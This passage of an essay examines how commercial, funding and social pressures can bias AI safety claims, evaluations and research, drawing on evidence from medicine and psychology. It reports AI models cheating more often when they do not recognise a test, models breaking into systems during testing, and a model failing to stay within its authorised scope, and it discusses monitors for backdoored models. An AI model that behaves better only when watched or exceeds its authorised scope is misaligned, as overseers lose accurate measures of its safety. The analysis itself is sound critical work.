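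These figures still do not measure how much safer Mythos 5.2 appears because it recognises tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size of that effect, or even its direction. An outside experiment found a large effect in Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed its predecessor's cheating rate, from 57% to 53%.

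If that difference were typical, a test that the model recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five. It may well not be, since peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, called it very tentative, and chose a prompt change that was likely to have an effect. But the experiment was simple, so Anthropic could run it on a much larger scale and publish the result beside its safety scores.

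Readers disagree about whether the investors' document is franker than the system cards. News reports treated the risk section as alarming. thezvi, who has followed the company closely, thought that the filing played down the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly and made Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Both readings could be fair. The law gives a company a reason to mention every serious risk, but no reason to describe any of them vividly, and investors might pay less for shares in a company that did.

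Anthropic also had to explain its models' break-ins to a third audience, the US Congress. It wrote in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration was a partner's mistake that had left the models connected to the internet. This explanation favoured the company, since customers will forgive a mistake in setting up a test more readily than bad behaviour by the model. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company later retreated from the letter.

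A developer has similar discretion when it decides whether a model has crossed one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* disputes this, because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, so it does not settle whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. thezvi accepts the company's decision on biological weapons and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment was low.

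### Legal penalties for misleading safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive public claims about safety if they would matter to a reasonable customer. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company breaks the order. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, though an investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law. The FTC's subpoenas cover marketing material, so investigators can compare a company's advertising with its own test results.

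California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

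Neither law would easily cover a claim like "the world's most aligned model". Without an agreed measure of alignment, a regulator would struggle to prove the phrase false, and a court might dismiss it as ordinary advertising exaggeration. The figures of 18.8% and 3.4% are specific enough to be proved false, but nothing suggests that they are false. California's law would probably not apply to them anyway, because an unauthorised purchase falls far short of its threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

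The laws therefore deter fabrication, which carries a serious legal risk, much more than selective emphasis. A company that advertises its best accurate result and puts the rest in a long system card probably takes very little legal risk, since it can show that it disclosed everything. The penalties are also small compared with the sums at stake. Ten violations of the California law would cost at most $10 million, about a thousandth of the $9.8 billion in the shareholder example.

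### Whether warnings of danger are marketing too

Some critics think that commercial pressure leads AI companies to exaggerate the danger of their products rather than their safety. On this account, a company that says its model could destroy humanity will convince customers that the model is capable enough to do their accounts, or frighten governments into passing rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow.

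Two leaders of AI companies were discussing the danger before they had models to sell, which counts against the idea that companies invented it as marketing. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Researchers with no company to promote say much the same, as do people such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, who risked or gave up valuable shares.

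Fear of powerful AI is older than the business of selling it, but a sincere belief can still become commercially useful. OpenAI warned that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and withheld the most dangerous functions from general users. But the warning also made the product look impressive. It appears in the launch post alongside a perfect score on a hacking benchmark and the suggestion that such skills will help defenders. Warnings that a model is extremely powerful deserve more caution than admissions that a safety method failed, because only the warnings make the product more attractive.

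A share offering is a fairly good test of the theory that AI companies talk about extinction as marketing. If such talk raised a company's value, Anthropic would have had strong reason to emphasise it in its filing for investors, especially as it already had a legal incentive to disclose risks. Yet thezvi complained that the filing made too little of the danger. This is one commentator's judgement of one document, but it fits better with a company that expects such talk to put investors off.

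The theory about regulation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to Calvin, would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit it. Amodei answered such criticism by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53, and thezvi agreed that the costs were substantial.

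Warnings about AI and safety claims can also support each other. If customers believe that AI agents are dangerous, calling an agent the "most aligned" gives them a stronger reason to choose it. A reader can accept that the danger is real and still ask for evidence that a particular company has reduced it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Commercial pressure does not always stop a company from acting on poor safety results. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the income and publicity of a new flagship, at least for a time, because of its own tests, which suggests that they could produce unwelcome results and that managers would act on them.

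The decision partly served the company's own interests, because another incident involving a released model after the Hugging Face break-in would have been expensive in lost customers and legal trouble. When a failure would be public and costly, a company's commercial interest may favour caution. Companies probably face more pressure to overstate safety when customers are unlikely to notice a failure or trace it to the model.

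Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the next model in the line fell short at this. The earlier scores may have been accurate for Astra, but they evidently did not show that OpenAI had a training method that would reliably produce the same behaviour in the next model.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reports. A few weeks earlier, by thezvi's reading, the company had told investors that it would not slow the general pace of AI development unless the rest of the industry did too. These statements are compatible because a company can hold back an unsafe model without slowing its research overall. Outsiders will learn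 more about the promise the next time Anthropic has a model that is ready to sell but has failed a safety test.

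## Dependence on a small number of funders

Safety researchers outside the AI companies have no product to sell, so they depend on funders. For many non-profits, the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One recipient is Epoch AI, the non-profit behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million, including $22.7 million from the latest grant.

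### How funding tilts reports without instructions

Suppose the team with the backdoor monitor leaves its company and sets up a non-profit. It has to choose whether to improve its monitor, which reads a model's internal activity, or the cheaper AI code reader. A large donor is known to be enthusiastic about interpretability, so the team applies for money to work on the monitor. If ten other teams do the same, the literature will soon contain many papers on monitors and few on code readers. An outsider could easily take the number of papers as a sign that monitors are promising. The monitors will also have a weak baseline to beat, because nobody has paid to improve the code reader.

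Suppose a team developing a monitor for AI models gets a one-year grant and has to apply for renewal after nine months. It can use the time for a demonstration that will almost certainly succeed, or for a hard test on unfamiliar models that might show the monitor is useless. Both would be honest research, but only the demonstration is almost certain to give the team a good result to put in its application.

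Renewal decisions can then distort the record further. Suppose 100 teams work on a method with no value, and each has a 20% chance of getting a result that looks like progress in its first year. If donors renew only the apparent successes, about 20 teams remain, and all of them can truthfully report an encouraging result, while the other 80 or so have no money to write up what went wrong.

Donors also copy each other. A small foundation without technical staff may reasonably ask a larger one which agendas look promising. If two small foundations follow the large one's advice, the agenda has three funders but only one independent judgement behind it. The team may list all three in its next application, and a fourth donor may find the list persuasive.

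Critics of Open Philanthropy complained that grantees learned, without being told, which opinions and associations would cost them money. One of these critics had a grievance because his organisation could not get funding from Open Philanthropy, and outsiders cannot easily check a claim about unwritten rules. But the mechanism he described requires only that grantees guess what a donor wants.

Donors who want to prevent a catastrophe have a strong reason to find out that a method does not work, since continuing to fund it would waste money and leave the danger in place. They could pay for replications or promise to renew a team's grant whatever its experiment shows. Donors therefore need not favour good news, but they tend to when they cannot tell a hard test that failed from a badly run project, or when the staff member who chose the agenda would be embarrassed by its failure.

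### Government institutes and venture-backed companies

Researchers at government institutes depend on ministers instead of donors. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US replaced "safety" in its own institute's name with "standards and innovation". Changes like these mostly affect which questions researchers study. A government that hopes to attract investment from AI companies might also prefer reassuring answers, although the UK institute did publish the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

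Venture capital creates a much more direct interest in success. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability research and tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round that included Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire said when it announced the second round that it had used interpretability to roughly halve a language model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. It also said it had found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the internals of a biological model.

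Goodfire's investors will make money only if interpretability becomes useful enough to sell, so the company has a reason to describe its results as favorably as the evidence allows. Its headline figure for hallucinations compares the trained model with the original, so it does not show whether interpretability reduced false statements more than other training methods would have. Customers limit this incentive somewhat because they can stop paying for a tool that does not help them, but they are much less able to judge whether the tool would catch a dangerous model.

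### METR's money and free model access

METR assesses AI companies' own claims about risk, so its independence matters more than that of most non-profits. METR says it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

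METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first very large grant, about $17 million of a $38 million commitment arranged by a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. The news site Protos reports in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that by September 2026 METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubles this to "$142M" a year, which is probably misleading because donors often spread a commitment over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

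METR does accept access to the companies' models and what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed. It uses these for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, listed free access as one of METR's "conflicting incentives". She also listed its willingness to take donations from employees of AI companies, as long as these made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction.

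Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but its operational independence is debatable. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee on Anthropic's behalf, White (2026) accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

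### The allegations of September 2026

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed METR as an embedded evaluator, the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of being "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass (2026) argued that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and financed a network of organisations that included METR. He claimed that METR could not risk harming Anthropic because its own funders would suffer. He also claimed that the same money paid for alarming journalism about AI, which created demand for METR's services. Protos reported his claims without verifying them.

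Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. Bass presents this figure as a minimum, but it is the top of Forbes' range. Moskovitz confirmed that his shares were entirely in "our foundation" and said he got no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures but gives away much of Good Ventures' money.

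The link from that stake to METR is much weaker. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, which contradicts the literal claim about a payroll. Its published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from many donors, so it doesn't rule out an indirect contribution.

Two supporters on the list have documented ties to early Anthropic investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Although METR refuses money from AI companies, its funding is therefore not entirely separate from people who have invested in them. These ties do not show that either man still owns Anthropic shares or has tried to influence METR.

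Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, gives away 5% of its assets each year and sends a tenth of its grants to METR. If a harsh METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million and METR's annual grant would fall by about $385,000, around half a percent of the $71 million METR had just raised. METR would lose far more if an offended donor stopped giving, or if the companies withdrew access to their models.

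Bass's two accusations also imply opposite biases. METR would play down the dangers of Anthropic's models if it wanted to protect Anthropic's share price, but exaggerate them if it wanted to increase alarm about AI. Many of METR's donors worry about catastrophic risk, so METR may face more pressure to find danger than to find safety, but readers can't tell from the funding alone which way a particular assessment leans.

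METR clearly has an interest in good news on one subject, its own agenda of independent evaluation, because it has to persuade donors that independent evaluation works. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) tells donors that deeper access had allowed METR to state a limit on risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed, and refers to what "the work you are supporting" had made possible. This may well be accurate, but METR is reporting on its own work to the people who will decide whether to fund more of it.

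Personal relationships could matter as much as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. Gyges praises METR's candour, without which outsiders would have had trouble finding out about these ties.

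An evaluator could charge for its work instead of looking for donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the organisations that commission its evaluations to pay a market rate. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation, and Apollo will not accept work that would misrepresent its results. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but Apollo still needs the company to hire it again. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors, but it still needs the companies' cooperation.

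### What medical research shows about sponsors

Nobody has measured how much funding changes the results of AI safety research. The best measurement from another field is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017). They collected 75 papers that each compared drug or medical device studies by source of funding, and combined the findings where they could.

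Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

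Poor research methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies assigned patients randomly and kept track of them about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers interpret those results.

Another possible explanation, which a quality check can miss, is the choice of comparison. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the manufacturer-funded trials. The paper's title describes the contradictory results: *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. A sponsor could get such results from a properly randomised trial by giving the rival drug at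 an unsuitable dose.

The Cochrane comparison is observational, so something other than bias could explain part of the gap. Manufacturers may abandon weak drugs early and pay for large trials only when they expect success, which would make sponsored results more favourable even if every researcher were impartial.

The problem of weak comparisons carries over to safety research almost unchanged. A team can run a careful experiment and still make its monitor look better than it is by testing it against a badly tuned code reader. People who check only whether the experiment was well run will not notice. Conclusions in safety research can also go further than the results, as OpenAI's claim to have the world's "most aligned" model illustrates.

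Only some funders of AI safety research have a drug sponsor's motive. An AI company that reports on its own model, or a company like Goodfire that reports on its own method, resembles a drug manufacturer testing its own drug. A philanthropic funder lacks this motive because a false report of success earns it nothing. The researchers it funds are under pressure mainly because they need another grant. The Cochrane review did not measure that pressure, and university researchers who depend on grants were often in its comparison group.

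The figure of 1.27 from medicine does not carry over to safety research. Drug trials usually have a registered plan, agreed measures of success and a regulator who examines the data. Safety research mostly lacks these protections, so the bias could be larger than in medicine. It could also be smaller where researchers release their code and a model that anyone can test. Too few independent studies of the same safety methods exist to find out.

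### Disclosure and its limits

The usual remedy is to tell readers who paid. The disclosure in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is unusually useful because it links the authors' interests to particular recommendations. It was written under the conflict-of-interest policy of RAND, a research organisation. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and two of them own shares in it. The disclosure lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including new auditing protocols and public-private partnerships. It also says Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the disclosure lists the recommendations that could help that company.

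Five of the paper's ten top-ranked priorities match a commercial interest that an author declared. This does not show that the ranking is biased, because outside experts gave the scores and security companies naturally sell things that experts consider important. But a sceptical reader can use these matches to choose which items to examine. The statement of interests is incomplete because it has no entry for the author employed by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company.

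RAND also gave the disclosure to its peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the recommendations, and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts of interest. It said research showed that such information makes reviewers scrutinise work more closely. But *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial with about 1,500 manuscripts at a medical journal, found that reviewers who received the authors' disclosures gave much the same ratings as reviewers who did not. RAND's reviewers had specific questions to answer, which may work better than disclosure alone.

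Disclosing a conflict of interest can even leave the audience worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Each guesser received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The experimenters told only some guessers about this conflict.

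Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $20 on average, while those who knew that the guesser would learn of the conflict suggested about $24. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of a little over $3, but this did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate and they earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, because the guesser had received fair warning, and also gave them a reason to exaggerate, to offset the expected discount.

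Unlike these advisers, safety researchers usually believe what they write and have a reputation to lose if a later test contradicts them. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could choose whether to take on a conflict were more likely to avoid it when they would have to disclose it. METR may be responding to a similar pressure when it refuses donations that it would otherwise have to explain.

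Disclosure also has to come early enough to be useful. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, without making clear that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder.

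METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it could not remove. For these disclosures to be as useful as RAND's statement, METR would need to state which major donors hold shares in the company under review, how much of METR's budget those donors provide, and which assessors have close ties to the company's staff. It would also need to give a dollar value for the free tokens. METR's funding page calls them significant but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell whether METR could do without them.

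## Reputation and attachment to one's own research

Disclosure rules deal mostly with money. But a researcher with a permanent job, no shares and no need for another grant can still badly want a method to work because they have spent years on it.

Suppose the leader of the backdoor monitor team has worked on such monitors for eight years. She can interpret a model's internal activity better than almost anyone, and that skill would lose much of its value if developers chose the code reader instead. When the monitor misses a backdoor, she can think of a dozen repairs, but she would need a year or two to get as good at improving code readers. So she spends her time trying to fix the monitor and seldom runs the experiment that might persuade her to abandon it.

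If two doctoral students are writing theses on the monitor, dropping it this year could leave them with nothing to submit, so she has a decent reason to delay that decision and first run experiments that will give them something to publish. She has also predicted in a well-known talk that monitors will catch most backdoors within three years. A bad result in the second year does not refute the prediction, and after a bad result in the third she can argue that the test used the wrong kind of backdoor.

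Her friends in the field may understate their doubts about the monitor or keep quiet, and she may be slow to run a test that would embarrass one of them. She also chose this work because she thinks AI could kill a great many people. That should make her want to find a failure early, but it also makes the failure harder to accept, because she would have to conclude that eight years of work had done little to prevent the danger.

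A claim can keep its standing after it is publicly refuted. Von Hippel (2022) describes an influential economics paper which claimed that growth falls almost to zero once a country's debt exceeds 90% of its annual output. A graduate student found errors that invalidated the claim, and newspapers around the world covered the discovery. Within two years, citations of the original paper had stopped growing. It still received about 400 a year, three times as many as the paper that exposed the errors, though some of those citations may have been critical.

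### Experiments that assign people a side

Over eight years, the team leader has accumulated reasons to favour her monitor. Researchers have produced a similar bias in under an hour in people with no previous connection to the question.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which 98 business students were paired as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned money or course marks for a guess close to the true figure, $30,560. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendants'. Nine of 26 pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees.

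The settlement counted towards these students' grades, so they did have a stake in it, but a biased guess about the judge could only hurt them.

Another 23 pairs received a warning that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to write down the weaknesses in theirs. The gap between their guesses shrank to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. Simply telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research. People who were told about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

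People's sense of fairness shifts in the same way. In an older study that Babcock and colleagues recount, participants were told that one person had been paid $25 for seven hours of work, and were asked what would be fair pay for another who had worked ten. They chose $35.24 on average when they were the one who had worked ten hours, and $30.29 when someone else had. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute such differences to people evaluating information selectively, and also report a fairness bias among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. A safety researcher makes a similar judgement when deciding whether an outside test of their method was fair.

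*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) came closer to ruling out money as the explanation. In one of its experiments, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After giving their advice, the advisers privately sent the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. The experimenters had asked them to be impartial and offered $3 for an estimate within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

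Some advisers received $9 whatever price their client got, so they gained nothing by taking the client's side. How advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Advisers suspected that their role had influenced them, but the influence they reported added up to a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, when the real gap was nearly $8 million.

In a further experiment every adviser received the flat fee, and the gap was still about $5 million. Some advisers never met their client and others spent a few minutes chatting with theirs about home towns and hobbies, but this made no significant difference either. These results are weak evidence that pay and friendship do not matter, because each combination of role and condition had only about nine advisers, and a few minutes' chat is hard to compare with a ten-year friendship.

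Professional experience did not eliminate the bias either. Moore and colleagues gave auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company under review had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

The advisers had only $3 to gain from accuracy, while a scientist risks far more by being wrong in public. The advisers may also have wanted their private estimates to match what they had just told their clients, as Moore and colleagues accept. That possibility hardly weakens the comparison with researchers, because they have usually published a claim before they judge new evidence on it.

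People can also remain biased after they give up the role that biased them and have no motive left, which is why Spamann (2024), writing about lawyers, prefers "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning." One explanation is that they have already arranged the evidence into a coherent story and continue to believe it. If that is right, a safety researcher who leaves a company or sells their shares may still overrate the method they worked on there.

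### Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials

The best measurements of this bias among working scientists come from psychotherapy, because many trials compare two treatments and the researchers often prefer one, a preference called researcher allegiance. Reviewers measure it by checking whether the researchers developed a therapy, trained or supervised the therapists who delivered it, or argued for it in print, according to National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*.

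Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 estimate that researchers' allegiance to a therapy explained 69% of the variation in results. Later figures are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. That is still a substantial effect. If every trial had a winner and each therapy had equally many supporters and wins, this correlation would mean that the researchers' favourite won about 63% of the time.

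The correlation could also arise without any bias, if researchers come to prefer the therapies that work best. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this with 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they assumed were equally effective. If this explanation were right, allegiance should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12% of the variation in them. The test depends on the therapies actually being equally effective.

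A rival explanation is that committed researchers deliver their own method better, so patients in the favoured group may recover more without anyone misreporting anything. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* suggests that a researcher's enthusiasm may lead therapists to be more committed to one treatment than the other, and to carry it out better. Other clinics might match the result with proper training if the favoured therapy does well because experts deliver it, but the advantage will disappear in a fair comparison if it arose because the researchers delivered the comparison treatment badly.

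Some evidence suggests that weak comparison treatments are part of the problem. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) studied 79 comparisons and found that researchers' allegiance to a treatment was more strongly associated with outcome where the trial's methods were poor. Differences in how well the two treatments were conceived accounted for part of the association.

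In an AI safety study that compares a monitor with a code reader, barely tuning the code reader would exaggerate the monitor's advantage, but an outside group with little experience of monitors may set one up badly and underrate it. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes how some psychotherapy trials deal with this by having each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side of the trial. A comparison of backdoor detectors could likewise have each detector's supporters plan and supervise its use.

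In the 2013 analysis, the size of the allegiance effect depended on whether the researchers behind each meta-analysis believed in allegiance bias. Those who did were more likely to find it, according to *allegiance effects* (2016), a blog post about the paper.

### Replications by the original authors and by others

*Replications in Psychology Research* (Makel et al., 2012) searched a century of articles in 100 leading psychology journals for replications, studies that repeat earlier research to see whether the result holds. Most of the replications succeeded, but success was significantly less likely when the replication and the original study had no authors in common. *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty* (Makel and Plucker, 2014) found the same pattern in education research.

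*Replication*, an article on medical education, gives approximate figures for the education study. Almost two-thirds of its 221 replications succeeded, but only about half of those by entirely different authors did. The original authors did more than half of the replications, so their own success rate must have been around 80%.

The psychology sample has a serious weakness. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports that database searches like the one Makel and colleagues used miss over 80% of the articles whose authors say they replicated something. The missing replications might show a different pattern.

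A survey of biomedical researchers, *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, points the same way. By its counts, 43% of those who had tried to repeat their own published work had failed at least once, compared with 82% of those who had tried to repeat another team's. These figures rely on recollection, and someone who attempts more replications of other people's work has more chances to fail.

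Motivated reasoning is only one possible reason for the gap. The original researchers know unwritten details of the procedure, while outsiders may work with different people in a different place. *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility* (Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues, 2016) analysed 100 replication attempts in psychology and found that success was related to how much the topic was likely to vary with time, culture or location. For a safety method, though, dependence on the original setting is itself a problem, because a developer who installs the monitor on a new model will also be working in a different setting.

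Researchers sometimes demonstrate a finding more than once in the same paper to show that it is reliable. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* (Kunert, 2016) examined a project that tried to repeat 100 psychology findings, 97 of which had been statistically significant. About 89 should have succeeded if the original effects were real and as large as reported, but only 35 did. Findings that had been shown more than once in the original paper were no more likely to be repeated successfully. If safety research is similar, a team that tests its monitor on a second model of its own choosing adds less evidence that the monitor works than it seems to.

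### The social circle of AI safety

Nobody appears to have measured researcher allegiance in AI safety, but the field has several features that could strengthen it. Researchers often publish on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, writers can join the Alignment Forum only after earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. A newcomer who thinks a popular agenda is misguided may therefore have to impress the people who work on it.

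Like the rest of machine learning, safety researchers also rely on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. But many safety researchers outside universities never submit their work to the field's main conferences. Some told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that they were too busy or did not know how to write conference papers. Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. As a result, they seldom hear from competent outsiders with no stake in their research agenda.

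AI safety researchers also form a small social circle. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Close ties help researchers share results quickly and judge whom to trust, but they also make it more awkward to say that a friend's research agenda has failed.

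Such isolation can affect the evidence, because a team that does not know about an older method cannot use it as a baseline. Academic language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, ignore mainstream publications and reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this work "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But a fashionable agenda can still lose its proponents' support. Google DeepMind, for example, has cut back some of its work in the area.

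Another common claim is that safety researchers favour agendas that suit the skills they already have. This can be sensible. If the team leader can produce three good papers a year on monitors but only one on code readers, she should switch only if each paper on code readers is worth more than three on monitors. But she would mislead a funder if she called monitors the more promising approach when her real reason for choosing them was that she is good at them. The evidence for the claim is anecdotal, and some of it suggests that demand matters as well as skill. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' demand for advisers had pushed some academic language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability. Those researchers' existing skills were probably useful there, but they were also responding to what students wanted.

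### Criticism from inside the field

*What just happened?*, a forum essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that the future could unfold in so many ways that alignment researchers could nearly always find a scenario in which the work they wanted to do would reduce risk. It claims that ambition, or simply a strong wish to make a difference, led them to concentrate on those scenarios.

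The essay's main example is the "overhang" argument, which holds that faster AI progress now will use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and less dangerous. Researchers used it to defend speeding up different things, such as algorithms or investment, and each assumed that something else would stay scarce and limit later progress. Taken together, their arguments left almost nothing that would stay scarce.

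The author blames conformity for the lack of challenge. People were afraid to criticise the powerful in public, and the community's habit of assuming good faith protected those who were fooling themselves or lying. The author admits once strongly downvoting a post on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably out of fear that it would alienate OpenAI. This admission is more persuasive than the accusations against others because it embarrasses the author.

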